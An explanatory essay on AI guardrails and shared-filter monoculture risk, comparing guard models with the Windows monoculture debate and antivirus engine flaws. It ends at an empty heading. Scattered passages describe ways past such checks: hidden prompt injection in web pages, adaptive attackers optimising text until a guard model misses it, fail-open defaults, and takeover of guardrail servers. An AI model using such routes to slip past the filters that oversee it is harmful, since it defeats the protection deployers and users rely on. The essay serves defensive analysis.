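# Shared AI guardrails: common weaknesses and the security of safety software

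## What AI guardrails are and how they can fail

A guardrail is software around an AI model that checks inputs, outputs or proposed actions and can block them. It is separate from the model's own safety training, which makes the model more likely to refuse harmful requests. A company that rents or downloads a model can therefore add a guardrail without changing the model. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of a meeting of some 45 researchers and practitioners in San Francisco, describes such filtering as widespread practice in most chat applications. Developers usually treat it as one protection among several. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this approach defence in depth, in which developers combine safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring after release so that one can catch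 what another misses.

### One request through a product

A travel company might have an assistant that answers questions and books hotels. A customer asks it to find and book a room in Lisbon for Friday for under 150 euros.

An input filter checks the message before it reaches the main model. If the filter flags it as unsafe, the customer gets a stock refusal and the main model never runs. This also saves the cost of running the main model, as the testing firm Artificial Analysis notes in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made in partnership with NVIDIA that included some of NVIDIA's own models. The hotel request passes, so the assistant fetches some hotel pages. These may need checking too, because a web page can contain hidden instructions meant to hijack the assistant (prompt injection). *Guardrail Types*, part of the manual for NVIDIA's open-source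 library NeMo Guardrails, lists separate checks for user input, retrieved documents, the course of the conversation, calls to outside tools, and output. Input and output checks are the most common.

Next the main model writes a reply, and an output filter checks it before the customer sees it. This filter can catch harmful answers to requests that looked innocent. It is also harder to run than an input filter, which can often work at the same time as the main model, because it may have to hold back the text until the check finishes. Some products check only the input or only the output.

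Finally, the model proposes an action, here a call to the booking system with a hotel, a date and a payment. A check on the action examines the call itself. François and colleagues give as examples a spending limit and a rule that the user must approve anything that changes the state of the world. They also point out that checking calls one at a time can miss the harm done by a sequence of individually harmless steps, and they want checks that follow the whole run of an agent's actions. Among the web-browsing agents they compared in early 2025, OpenAI's Operator alerted the user to consequential actions, such as sending an email, while Proxy, from Convergence, came with no defences.

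### The kinds of guardrail and their publishers

The verdict at each of these points can come from different kinds of checks. A rule layer uses fixed, hand-written patterns and no trained model. The software company Red Hat shows a small example in *Chapter 1. Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails*, a manual for its AI platform. The example blocks any message that contains the word "password" or a number in the format of a US social security number. The same input always gets the same verdict, but the patterns ignore context, so they would also block a customer who only wants to reset a password.

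A guard model is a trained model that labels text as safe or unsafe, and it is often much smaller than the model it protects. Meta's Llama Guard 3, for instance, sorts unsafe text into 13 categories, from violent crimes to elections. Many guard models compute a score before assigning a label. In *Introducing Shieldstral* (August 2026), the French developer Mistral AI explains how its guard model does this. The deployer supplies a text and a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether it promotes physical violence. The model computes one number, *y*, for the answer "yes" and another, *n*, for "no". The score is e^*y* / (e^*y* + e^*n*), which lies between 0 and 1.

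An LLM judge is a general language model instructed in ordinary language to decide whether a text or action is acceptable. Red Hat's manual includes an example prompt that lists ten company rules for user messages, followed by the message and the question of whether to block it. The judge can be a separate model or the model being guarded. Using the same model means the company doesn't need a second one, but a text that confuses the model in its main job may well confuse it as a judge too.

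The distinction between guard models and judges has become less clear. Mozilla.ai's *Introducing any-guardrail* describes judges that combine elaborate prompts with extra training, and both Shieldstral and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard apply a policy that the deployer writes at the time of use. Products also combine different kinds of guardrail. For example, the AI module of Drupal, an open-source system for running websites, offers a pattern rule, a moderation service and an LLM check on the topic of conversation.

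A fairly small group of organisations publishes the common guardrails. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, tested 19 of them:

- five versions of Meta's Llama Guard
- two models each from Google (ShieldGemma), NVIDIA (Aegis), IBM (Granite Guardian) and OpenSafetyLab (MD-Judge)
- two moderation services from OpenAI, and one each from Microsoft and Amazon
- WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI
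- LLM Guard, which they ran with OpenAI's GPT-4o behind it

The Chinese developer Qwen (2025) has since released Qwen3Guard, and Mistral AI has released Shieldstral. Many of these models, like Meta's small attack detector Prompt Guard, have open weights, meaning that anyone can download, run and inspect the model's parameters. An attacker can therefore study such a filter in private before encountering it in a product.

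The field is also less varied than the list suggests. NVIDIA's first Aegis models are retrained versions of Llama Guard. The industry group MLCommons based a proof-of-concept safety benchmark on Llama Guard's classifications, so a product that uses Llama Guard could be rated by the same model.

Developers use published filters in large part because the alternatives take more work and resources. Kang and colleagues note that retraining a large model to follow a new policy takes a lot of data, computing power and time, whereas a small separate guard is easier to adapt. Building even a small guard from scratch requires many labelled examples of harm, and Mistral AI had to reconcile public datasets that disagreed about categories and labels. The finished product is free to download and runs on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025),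 a survey, identifies WildGuard's main advantage as being a separate moderation model that can serve different applications.

Developers also adopt shared guardrails because they are convenient. OpenAI's *Guardrails* library replaces the code a product normally uses to call OpenAI's models, then runs its checks automatically on every call. A wizard writes the configuration. Red Hat includes NVIDIA's library in its own platform without a separate subscription, so a Red Hat customer may run NVIDIA's code without ever having dealt with NVIDIA. François and colleagues mention the EU AI Act and the law on child abuse material and copyright as further reasons a developer may have to control what goes in and out of a system. They add that most closed models served over the internet already include some filtering, which leaves developers who build on open models with more of it to do themselves.

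A firm that gets a filter this way is using one that somebody else designed for somebody else's policy. According to Mozilla.ai, one of the biggest complaints about guard models is that they work badly in a company's own setting, because the categories do not match or the text is unlike the training data. Firms adopt them anyway, and when enough firms pick the same one they create a monoculture, in which many organisations depend on one component and a flaw in it affects them all.

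### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

A guardrail's miss rate is the share of harmful cases it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it blocks. Benchmarks often report recall, which is one minus the miss rate. If the guardrail produces a score, the deployer chooses a threshold and blocks everything that scores at or above it.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, report the counts needed to calculate both rates. They placed Jev, a model that returns a probability instead of a written answer, in front of a small chat model and tested the setup with 720 harmful and 250 harmless prompts.

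| Threshold | Harmful prompts let through | Miss rate | Harmless prompts blocked | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22 of 720 | 3.1% | 24 of 250 | 9.6% |
| 0.9 | 59 of 720 | 8.2% | 1 of 250 | 0.4% |

Raising the threshold nearly eliminated false alarms but let through more than twice as many harmful prompts. At a threshold of 0.5, the chat model refused five of the 22 harmful prompts that the guardrail missed and answered the other 17.

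Most requests in live traffic are harmless, so false alarms can far outnumber misses. About 7% of the prompts are toxic in ToxicChat, a collection of real prompts to a public chatbot that Artificial Analysis used in its comparison. If the rates in the table held for 10,000 such requests, the lower threshold would give about 21 misses and 893 false alarms, and the higher one about 57 misses and 37 false alarms. Everyday false alarm rates should probably be lower, because the harmless test prompts came from XSTest, which uses innocent questions with alarming words in them, such as "What is suicide?", which Jev blocked at 0.5. Miss rates also depend on the test set. At 0.5, Jev missed 19 of 200 harmful prompts from XSTest but only 3 of 520 from AdvBench, an easier set.

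The right threshold depends on which mistake is worse. Artificial Analysis suggests a permissive threshold for consumer chat and creative tools, and a strict one for clinical products or child safety. Two companies with the same guard model can therefore treat their users quite differently. But if they also give it the same policy, it ranks inputs in the same order for both, and the harmful text with the lowest score gets past both unless one sets a very low threshold.

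### Wrong verdicts, breakdowns and attacks on the filter itself

A guardrail can miss harmful input even when nobody is attacking it. Somebody in distress may use words unlike anything in the training data, or a bank may install a filter whose categories leave out the bank's own risks. On the finance cases in *POLY-GUARD*, Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught none of the unsafe texts, while the smaller of IBM's two Granite Guardian models caught 86%. Attackers can greatly increase the miss rate, however. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts to it, can keep changing a request until it passes. Kang and colleagues found that guardrails remained vulnerable to inputs that an algorithm had optimised against them.

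A guardrail can also break without an attack. A faulty update or a wrong setting may make it block everything or stop giving verdicts. If the verdicts stop, a product set to fail closed refuses requests until the filter is working again, which causes an outage for users. If the product is set to fail open, requests go through unchecked, and quite possibly nobody notices. Drupal's moderation check fails closed. OpenAI's Guardrails library fails open by default. When a check cannot run, for example because the configuration names an invalid model, the request continues as though the check had found nothing. The library's somewhat confusing name for this is "fail-safe" mode. Customers can switch on a stricter "fail-secure" mode, which raises an error instead, but presumably many never do.

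The remaining kind of failure does require an attacker, who exploits the guardrail's own code or replaces it. A guardrail is ordinary software that handles text from strangers and often holds credentials. In Red Hat's example set-up, the guardrail service has an access token, valid for two weeks, that lets it find and query the company's models. An attacker who takes over such a service may gain that access and the users' messages, however low the guardrail's miss rate is.

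Attackers have two main routes. The first is to exploit a flaw in the code. Publicly known software flaws are listed in a shared catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Each entry, called a CVE, has a number that companies can use to check whether they run an affected version. The second route is a supply-chain compromise, in which the attacker plants malicious code in a library or update that the victims trust, and their own systems fetch and install it. Both routes also exist for other safety tools, such as the scanners companies use to search their software for known flaws.

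A company can suffer any of these failures alone. When many companies rely on the same few filters, libraries and scanners, many products may fail together, and the safety software itself may become a way in for attackers.

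## The Windows monoculture debate, 2003 to 2010

Security specialists argued about monoculture long before there were AI filters to share. In the 2000s the shared component was Microsoft Windows, and the most visible threat was the worm, a program that copies itself between computers. The Blaster worm infected more than 1.4 million systems in less than a month in 2003, according to *Risks of Monoculture*, a column in *Communications of the ACM*. Specialists disagreed about whether a wider mix of operating systems would make such outbreaks smaller, and whether it would be worth the money.

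### The case against Windows

In September 2003, *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that the dominance of Windows was itself a security risk and made the case for more variety. Its seven authors were led by Dan Geer, chief technology officer of the security consultancy @stake. The paper cited one market researcher's estimate that Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002, and another's that its market share was above 97%.

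They began with the computers whose loss could harm a whole society. Some are unique and indispensable, such as those that run airport flight control or emergency calls. A government can identify these and spend heavily on guarding them. Ordinary computers matter because an attack can cascade, with each compromised machine attacking others. Cascades spread most easily among identical machines. Geer wrote in *Monopoly Considered Harmful* (Geer, 2003), a shorter article for the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy*, that when machines are identical, an attacker has no decisions left to make and only needs to find systems the attack hasn't reached yet.

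A backup generator protects a hospital from a random breakdown, but spare computers with the same flaw as the originals are vulnerable to the same attack. Geer and colleagues therefore wanted different kinds of systems in use, so that no single attack would affect them all. They compared this to farmers growing more than one crop.

Much of the paper was about Microsoft, which it accused of tying Office to Windows through complex, undocumented connections that kept customers from leaving. It also estimated that Microsoft's operating systems would have 15 to 35 times as many flaws as competing ones. That figure is weak because it came from a rule of thumb about the amount of code, not a count of flaws. The paper's point about patches was better. Microsoft was issuing a mandatory patch about every six days, more than most users could keep up with, and the patch that would have stopped the Slammer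 worm was six months old when the worm struck.

"CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" (2003) proposed that governments make Microsoft publish its interfaces and offer Office on Linux and the Mac at the same quality as on Windows. It also proposed that no operating system should exceed 50% of the installed base in a government or critical industry. It opposed splitting Microsoft into an operating system company and an applications company, arguing that this would just create two monopolies.

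Geer lost his job over the paper. The day after publication, his employer @stake, which had Microsoft as a customer, announced that he had left and gave his last day as the day before publication. Yet Geer had introduced himself to reporters as an @stake employee on the day the paper came out, as Fisher reported in *Security Expert Geer Sounds Off on Dismissal* (2003). Both companies denied that Microsoft had played any part. An unnamed @stake official quoted in Computerworld's *Anti-Microsoft security report mired in politics* (2003) said the issue was respect for clients, not the paper's content. @stake's research director, Chris Wysopal, accepted that diversity was part of defence in depth but disliked the paper's framing. He told Fisher, in *@stake Axes CTO Over Security Claims* (2003), that flaws in TCP/IP, the internet's basic communication rules, affect every computer online, and that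 nobody had ripped it out.

There were commercial interests on the other side too. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members included Microsoft's competitors Sun and Oracle, published the paper. The authors said nobody had funded the work.

### One hundred firms and one filter

Suppose that 100 firms use AI filters, and that any filter has a 5% chance of failing in a given year. If each firm has its own filter and the failures are independent, about five firms have a failure in an average year. More than ten do in only about 1% of years, and the chance that all 100 do in the same year is 0.05^100, or about 1 in 10^130. If the firms share one filter, the average is still five, but all 100 have a failure in 5% of years and none do in the rest.

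| | 100 separate filters | Two filters, 50 firms each | One shared filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of firms affected per year | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Years in which no firm is affected | 0.6% | 90.25% | 95% |
| Years in which at least 50 firms are affected | almost 0% | 9.75% | 5% |
| Years in which all 100 firms are affected | almost 0% | 0.25% | 5% |

A single firm has little reason to care which column it is in, since its own risk is 5% in all of them. The difference matters to people who depend on many firms at once. An insurer with enough money set aside for ten claims would run short about once in 90 years with separate filters and once in 20 years with a shared one. The middle column shows roughly what the 50% rule would achieve, making a total failure 20 times rarer but nearly doubling the frequency of years in which at least half the firms are affected.

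These failures are accidents, like the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed Windows computers in 2024. But attackers choose their targets, so sharing a filter makes an attack more likely as well as more widespread. Suppose finding a flaw in a filter costs an attacker 50,000, however many firms use it, and each of those firms yields 1,000. The attacker profits only if more than 50 firms use the filter. They would lose 49,000 on a filter used by one firm but make 50,000 on one shared by 100.

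*Risks of Monoculture* makes this point about incentives in words. Two Federal Reserve economists, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), express it mathematically in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* for AI agents that run on the same underlying model. In their analysis, the risk to the whole group grows with its size if the attacker's payoff rises with the number of users and the cost of an attack does not.

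The threshold in the example, though, depends on the number of users rather than market share. With 100 firms, a 50% cap leaves each filter with 50 users, and the attacker only breaks even. With 10,000 firms, it leaves each with 5,000 users, and the attacker makes 4.95 million from defeating either one. Cowan (2003), writing on the Bugtraq security mailing list a month before Geer's paper appeared, estimated that an intelligent adversary could defeat two different systems with about twice the effort of defeating one. The defender would also pay about twice as much. Windows had so many users that doubling the effort of the search would hardly have deterred anyone.

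The attacker's fixed cost can also fall. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) argues that language models can find thousands of easy flaws in products with thousands of users, whereas human attackers would have looked for one difficult flaw in a product with millions. If the search in the example cost 5,000, the threshold would be five users, and an obscure filter would offer much less protection.

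The best argument for sharing is that defenders also have fixed costs. Suppose a thorough search for flaws, with repairs, costs 100,000. If 100 firms share a filter, they can split this cost and pay 1,000 each. With separate filters they would pay 10 million in total, and most would probably go without. If the repairs raise the cost of finding the next flaw above 100,000, attacking all 100 firms is no longer profitable. But somebody has to pay for the search and repairs, and Nagaraj and Lee conclude that firms which can pass harm on to each other will spend too little on prevention when each decides for itself.

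### The first replies

*IEEE Security & Privacy* printed Geer's article beside a reply by Dave Aucsmith, who worked on security at Microsoft. In *Monocultures are hard to find in practice*, Aucsmith (2003) objected to two terms in the argument, "essentially the same software" and "cascading failures". The first is hard to define, because two computers may both run Windows in different versions and with different settings, and it is unclear how far they can differ before they no longer run essentially the same software. Two decades later, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law found no agreed measure or threshold for a monoculture in *Risks Associated with IT Monoculture Needs Further Examination*.

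In a sidebar called *Diversity has a cost*, Aucsmith argued that companies standardise because it makes systems cheaper to buy, run and maintain, and that a company with several systems may have to write its own applications several times. He pointed out that an airline does not try to fly as many types of aircraft as possible just to guard against a design defect grounding one of them. This fairly describes how one company behaves, but airlines collectively do fly many types. Each company in an industry could run a single operating system, and the industry could still meet Geer's 50% rule if enough companies chose different ones.

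Aucsmith also answered the farming analogy. Living things share much of their basic chemistry because it works well, but their defences vary. He thought computers were similar, because they shared standard interfaces but ran different antivirus programs and firewalls. His defence of a common operating system therefore relied partly on varied safety software, and a monoculture of AI guardrails would remove that variety.

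Whittaker (2003), a third contributor to the same issue, agreed in *No clear answers on monoculture issues* that one attack should not be able to reach every machine on the internet. But he thought it naive to treat monoculture as the main cause of the problem and eliminating it as the cure.

Microsoft's chief security strategist, Scott Charney, debated Geer at a conference in 2004. He objected to "forced diversity", which would overrule the customers who had chosen Windows. He also cited the Slammer worm, which by his figures had infected a tiny fraction of 1% of the machines on the internet and still slowed the network measurably. If so few machines could do that, he argued, the world would need millions of operating systems, not two (Fisher, *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture*, 2004). This is a serious problem for the 50% rule, because halving the number of vulnerable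 machines would have left far more than Slammer needed.

Most customers stayed with Windows. In 2006, eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* put Windows' share at 97%, about the same as in 2003. Businesses expected diversification to cost them more than it returned.

### One system, with differences inside it

The United States Air Force went further than most customers and decided to run virtually the same operating system and applications on all its new desktop computers. Its chief information officer's staff asked for advice, and in October 2007 Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell University, brought together 18 speakers from industry and academia. Their report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (2008), distinguishes three classes of attack that monoculture affects differently.

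| Class of attack | What the attacker exploits | Effect of monoculture or diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Mistakes by the people who set up or add software to a machine | Monoculture helps, because experts can prepare one careful set-up for everyone |
| Technology | Design or programming errors by the software's maker | Monoculture hurts, because every machine has the same errors |
| Trust | Machines' readiness to accept requests from one another | Diversity hurts, because the attacker can pick the weakest kind of machine and use it to reach the rest |

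Birman and Schneider advised the Air Force to go ahead with a standard set-up. They believed that configuration mistakes caused most vulnerabilities at the time, and that a standard set-up would remove many of them. They admitted that nobody had given the workshop any data on this, which is a sizeable gap because their advice depends on which kind of vulnerability is most common. They also expected that once the easy configuration attacks stopped working, attackers would look for errors in Windows itself, where a monoculture would be most exposed.

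Their answer to that was automated diversity, in which a computer makes random changes to its own copy of a program without changing what the program does. The main example is randomised memory layout. Many attacks depend on knowing where a program keeps certain code or data in memory. Identical copies keep them in the same places, so an attacker can work out the locations once and use them on every machine. Randomisation changes the locations on each machine, so an attack that worked on one usually targets the wrong place on another. Windows Vista did this for the operating system and Windows XP did not, so Birman and Schneider wanted the Air Force to move quickly to Vista.

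Automated diversity avoids several of the earlier objections. It produces as many variants as there are machines, much closer to Charney's millions than two brands of operating system would be. Staff still have only one system to learn and one set of applications to maintain. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) called the conventional view of monocultures oversimplified and misleading, and described a monoculture with automated diversity as "a very sensible defense".

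Automated diversity also has limits, which the workshop report describes. An attack can still succeed by luck, and researchers had already beaten some of the schemes. When the protection works, the program usually crashes. That is much better than a break-in if the aim is to keep secrets, but it is still a serious problem for an air force that needs its computers to stay on. Software that fails in the field is also harder to debug when every copy is different. And automated diversity can't help with a flaw in a shared standard, such as the languages web pages use, because every copy has to follow the standard to work.

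### Schneier's second thoughts

Bruce Schneier (not the Schneider of the Air Force workshop), one of Geer's six co-authors, returned to the subject in December 2010 in an exchange with Marcus Ranum, a security specialist who had rejected the 2003 paper at the time. In *Software Monoculture*, Schneier still thought the basic analysis made sense as far as it went, but he found three flaws in it.

The first was that computers vary more than the potatoes whose near-total failure ruined Ireland in the 1840s. The Storm worm infected between one and ten million of more than a billion possible victims. The others were protected by updated antivirus software, a stricter network or some other difference. At those rates, an attack succeeds against at most about 1% of users. In the example of the 100 firms, a 1% success rate would raise the attacker's threshold from 50 users to 5,000.

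Schneier also argued that the 2003 paper had played down the drawbacks of diversity. A company that runs half its machines on Windows and half on Linux needs more expertise, and he thought one system run by experts was far safer than two run by people who knew them less well. This repeats the configuration argument, but it applies only to a mixture within one company. As a reader pointed out in the comments under the essay, a farmer may grow only one or two kinds of potato, but the whole region needs variety.

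His last objection was that two operating systems, or routers from three makers, are nothing like the hundreds of varieties of South American potato. "Two is little better than one," he wrote. The table above suggests he was partly right. Two independent systems make a total failure much rarer, but large failures become more frequent, and a determined attacker can carry out both searches. He also said that a network is about as secure as its weakest part, so a varied network gives an attacker more kinds of weakness to try. That holds if one compromised machine opens the way to the others, as in Birman and Schneider's trust attacks, but not for separate companies with no access to each other's systems.

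Schneier thought that monoculture was dangerous but that protecting existing infrastructure mattered more than diversifying it.

### From Windows to trained filters

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the 2003 argument about general-purpose AI models: when many applications depend on the same model, a fault in it can reach all of them. The argument fits shared guard models even better in one respect. Aucsmith and Schneier could point to differences between Windows computers, but two firms that download the same guard model and give it the same policy and threshold will get the same verdict on the same text, whatever firewalls or antivirus programs they have.

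Firms that share a filter can still set different thresholds and policies, and the main model may refuse a request that the filter let through, as the chat model in Cognetti and Krishnamachari's test sometimes did. These differences are much smaller than the ones that kept Storm away from 99% of its possible victims.

Cascades are less of a worry with filters. A text that one filter misjudges does not spread to others by itself, so somebody has to send it to each product. But an attacker who uses a flaw in the filter's own code to take over the server that runs it may well be able to reach other machines.

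Automated diversity doesn't transfer well to guard models. Randomising the memory layout can protect the program that runs a guard model, just as it protects Windows, though if the product fails open, the resulting crash lets text through unchecked. But randomisation can't change which texts the model misses, because it is designed to preserve the program's behaviour, including its wrong verdicts. A wrong verdict is closer to a flaw in a shared standard, which Birman and Schneider said automated diversity could not fix.

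Copies of a model will give different verdicts only if the copies themselves differ. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*, tried this with image classifiers. They imagined a seller with many customers, one of whom searches for images that fool their own copy and then uses them against another customer. If the copies are identical, every such image works on all of them. When the researchers trained copies separately from different random starting points, images found by one attack method on a set of traffic signs worked on a second copy 6.5% of the time. Training a copy for each customer is expensive, so they also tried altering the parameters of a finished model to give each copy its own decoy weaknesses for the attacker's search to find. This reduced the rate to 0.5%.

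These numbers are encouraging, but they come from small changes to images, and the attacker could neither see the parameters nor probe the victim's copy at length. The protection also weakened gradually when several customers pooled their copies. Open-weight models are harder to protect this way, because everyone starts from the same public file and an attacker can study it freely. A firm could alter its own copy, but any harmful text that the original misinterprets would presumably still get through.

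Separately trained filters are more promising. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts earlier findings that many tasks have many equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. A firm could then choose a less common filter without accepting a higher miss rate. Researchers have to measure how often real safeguards miss the same texts.

Adding a second filter to a product lets fewer harmful texts through but gives attackers more software to break into. If each filter misses 5% of harmful texts and the misses are independent, only 0.25% get past both. But if each filter independently has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that gives an attacker access, the chance that at least one does is 9.75%. Cowan's rule of twice the effort and Schneier's point about the weakest part are both about break-ins, so neither is a good guide to how many harmful texts get through.

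The configuration argument applies almost unchanged to filters. Few firms have staff who know how to set up a guard model, so one good default can protect thousands of firms. A poor default spreads just as widely. For example, the fail-open setting in OpenAI's Guardrails library applies to every customer who never changes it.

Users of identical software can also help one another. In *Application Communities*, Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis proposed that independent users of the same program monitor it together and alert the others when one of them detects an attack. A company that runs an online moderation service is well placed to do something similar, because it sees all its customers' traffic and can update the filter for all of them at once. A firm that downloads a guard model has to report what it sees and install new versions itself. Firms can be slow to install updates, and Slammer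 infected those that had not applied a patch released six months earlier.

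## Antivirus software as a target of attack

An antivirus program can have flaws like any other software, and its job makes those flaws unusually dangerous. Both sides of the Windows debate nonetheless counted antivirus software as a protection.

### Why scanners are exposed

An antivirus scanner has to examine files that may come from attackers. To do this, it parses each file, breaking it down according to the rules of its format. Documents, emails, programs and compressed archives have different formats, and each format needs its own parsing code. If that code contains a mistake, an attacker may be able to take control of the scanner with a malformed file that corrupts its memory.

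Antivirus software needs even more code to handle disguised programs. Malware authors can compress a program so that it looks different from the original. Antivirus makers respond with unpackers, which reverse the compression, and emulators, which run the program inside a simulated computer. Ormandy (2016), of Google's security research team Project Zero, called both hugely complicated and a continuing source of flaws. The team had already described such flaws in products from Comodo, ESET, Kaspersky and FireEye.

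Scanning is also automatic, so the scanner may examine a suspicious attachment even if the user never opens it. Microsoft's (2017) advisory on a flaw in its own scanner lists several ways an attacker could get a file scanned, including through a web page, an email, an instant message or an upload to a server that hosts other people's files.

Privilege, meaning what the operating system allows a program to do, adds to the risk. A scanner has to read every user's files and remove the dangerous ones, so it usually runs with very high privileges. An attacker who exploits a flaw in an ordinary user's photo viewer gets that user's rights, but the same flaw in a scanner can give the attacker control of the whole computer. *Windows Defender's Sandbox* (Stevens, 2018) explains that a lot of code means many potential bugs, and that an exploitable bug in a highly privileged program is a high risk. Some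 security products run code in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a mistake can crash the machine even without an attacker, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did.

### The Witty worm

On 19 March 2004, a worm called Witty began to spread through a flaw in firewalls and intrusion detectors from Internet Security Systems (ISS). Like antivirus programs, these products analysed hostile data automatically. *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004) describes Witty as the first widespread worm to attack a security product and the first to carry a destructive payload. It repeatedly overwrote random parts of the hard disk until the computer stopped working.

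Shannon and Moore measured the outbreak with a "network telescope", a block of about one in 256 of all internet addresses, with almost no real computers behind them. Witty sent copies of itself to random addresses, so about one in 256 copies arrived at the telescope, and the researchers could see which machines had sent them. They put the number of infected computers at 12,000 at most. The worm reached most of them within 45 minutes.

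Witty also started suspiciously fast, with 110 infected machines in the first ten seconds. There were 12,000 vulnerable computers among some 4.3 billion addresses, so a random guess would find one about once in 360,000 tries. At the average infected machine's rate of 357 packets a second, a single copy would have needed roughly 17 minutes to find its first victim. Shannon and Moore concluded that whoever released Witty either had a list of vulnerable machines or already controlled some.

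In *Witty once more*, a post for the antivirus company F-Secure, Mikko (2004) thought the total of 12,000 was too low. Many machines had damaged themselves before the telescope could detect them, and others were behind firewalls that may have blocked their traffic.

Even if the true figure was much higher, Witty was small compared with Slammer, which infected between 75,000 and 100,000 computers. Witty therefore only partly supports the diversity argument. Using an uncommon product did not keep its customers safe, although the product's rarity limited the damage to everyone else. The break-even calculation for the 100 firms assumed that the attacker wants a profit, but a worm that wrecks its victims' disks offers no obvious way to make one.

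The security firm eEye had discovered the flaw on 8 March, and ISS released corrected versions fairly quickly, ten days later. Witty appeared the day after the announcement. Its victims had taken the trouble to install a firewall, and they had about one day to patch it. Shannon and Moore thought this showed that security could not depend on users applying patches. They wanted software makers to prevent more flaws and to provide protection that worked without the user's help.

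### Sophos and Symantec

Ormandy's earlier paper *Sophail* (2012) described a series of flaws in the products of the British company Sophos. The worst let an attacker take over a computer just by sending it an email, even if nobody opened it.

The flaws affected Sophos customers on Windows, Mac and Linux. They also affected other companies' customers, because Sophos licensed its scanning engine to makers of routers and other network equipment. Cisco (2012) confirmed that its IronPort email and web security appliances were vulnerable if set to use Sophos.

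Sophos's software weakened other programs too. On Windows computers, it effectively disabled randomised memory layout, the same automated diversity that Birman and Schneider had recommended to the Air Force. Ormandy pointed out that disabling it gave attackers a uniform target.

Ormandy sent Sophos a draft of the paper on 10 September 2012. Sophos confirmed the flaws within days but said it lacked the resources to fix them all in one release. According to iTnews' *Multiple critical flaws flagged in Sophos*, Sophos fixed some on 22 October and others from 5 November, six and eight weeks after receiving the draft. It planned to fix further problems by 28 November. Cisco supplied the corrected engine on 13 November, eight days after Ormandy published the paper, and knew of no attacks on its customers.

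Among other changes, Sophos repaired the code that parsed several file formats and stopped its software from interfering with memory randomisation. It had first estimated that it would need six months to fix an earlier flaw in the program that fetched updates, though Ormandy thought the repair needed one line of code. After negotiation, it agreed to two months. Ormandy accepted that the company meant well but found it "clearly ill-equipped" to handle reports from one cooperative researcher. The paper advised companies to keep Sophos software off their most valuable networks and to rehearse switching it off everywhere at short notice.

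Four years later, Ormandy found similar problems at Symantec, whose business and Norton products used the same core engine. US-CERT's *Symantec and Norton Security Products Contain Critical Vulnerabilities* (2016), an alert from the American government's computer emergency team, listed 24 affected products on Windows, Mac and Linux. Attackers could exploit some of the flaws without any action by the user, so a worm could have spread through them. On Windows, Symantec also ran its unpackers in the kernel.

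Part of the engine came from open-source libraries that Symantec had not updated for at least seven years. Dozens of flaws since found in those libraries were already public, some with working exploits, so an attacker could have started with those.

Symantec released most of the repairs on 28 June, but had already fixed the kernel flaw on 16 May through its automatic update service. In its advisory, Symantec (2016) wrote that a successful attack would typically just crash the application, though it could do worse. That description seems too mild, given that Ormandy had built an exploit that worked every time against the default settings.

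A flaw in the shared engine exposed all the products at once, but the June fixes reached customers at different speeds. Norton products updated automatically, while administrators had to install new versions of several business products, and one Mac product for small businesses was not fixed until 13 July. Symantec also added checks to its development process to catch similar mistakes. Neither Symantec nor US-CERT knew of any attacks using the flaws.

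### Microsoft's engine and the sandbox

Microsoft's antivirus engine had a comparable flaw. Ormandy and a colleague, Natalie Silvanovich, discovered it on 6 May 2017, and Microsoft released an emergency fix two days later, according to CERT-EU's *Critical Microsoft Scripting Engine Memory Corruption Vulnerability* (2017). Microsoft used the engine in Windows Defender on Windows 7 to 10, in its antivirus products for businesses, and in its Exchange mail servers. A malicious file could give an attacker control of any of these systems as soon as the engine scanned it.

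Microsoft expected its automatic updates to deliver the fix within 48 hours. It already used them to send out descriptions of new malware, typically three times a day, so most customers did not need to do anything. The update also strengthened other parts of the engine. Microsoft had no reports of attacks when it published the advisory.

This is about the best a shared product can offer. A large company fixed the flaw in two days and repaired most copies in two more. Few makers of small antivirus programs could have done that. But the discoverers had reported the flaw privately. If a worm had appeared one day after the announcement, as Witty did, some computers would still have lacked the update.

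Fixing flaws one at a time still leaves a large amount of risky code running with high privileges. Sandboxing splits the scanner in two. The complicated parsing code moves into a sandbox, a separate process with very few rights, while a smaller part keeps the high privileges. The privileged part passes a file to the sandbox, receives a verdict, and removes the file if necessary. An attacker who takes over the parser then needs another flaw to reach the rest of the computer.

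Ormandy recommended sandboxing to antivirus makers in 2016 and complained that they often cut corners. Microsoft made a sandbox available for Defender on 26 October 2018, almost 18 months after the emergency fix. Microsoft describes Defender as the first full antivirus product with a sandbox.

Help Net Security's *Windows Defender can now run inside a sandbox* reported that the Defender engineer Adrian Marinescu's team had to balance the sandbox's security against performance and functionality. Passing files and verdicts between processes takes time, and a scanner does it constantly. The Hacker News (2018) noted that the sandbox could slow computers down and that Microsoft had left it off by default. Microsoft still describes it as a setting for administrators to enable, and few home users are likely to look for it.

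A sandbox may keep an attacker who controls the parser from reaching the rest of the computer, but the attacker can still make the parser report that a malicious file is harmless.

### Defender exploits in 2026

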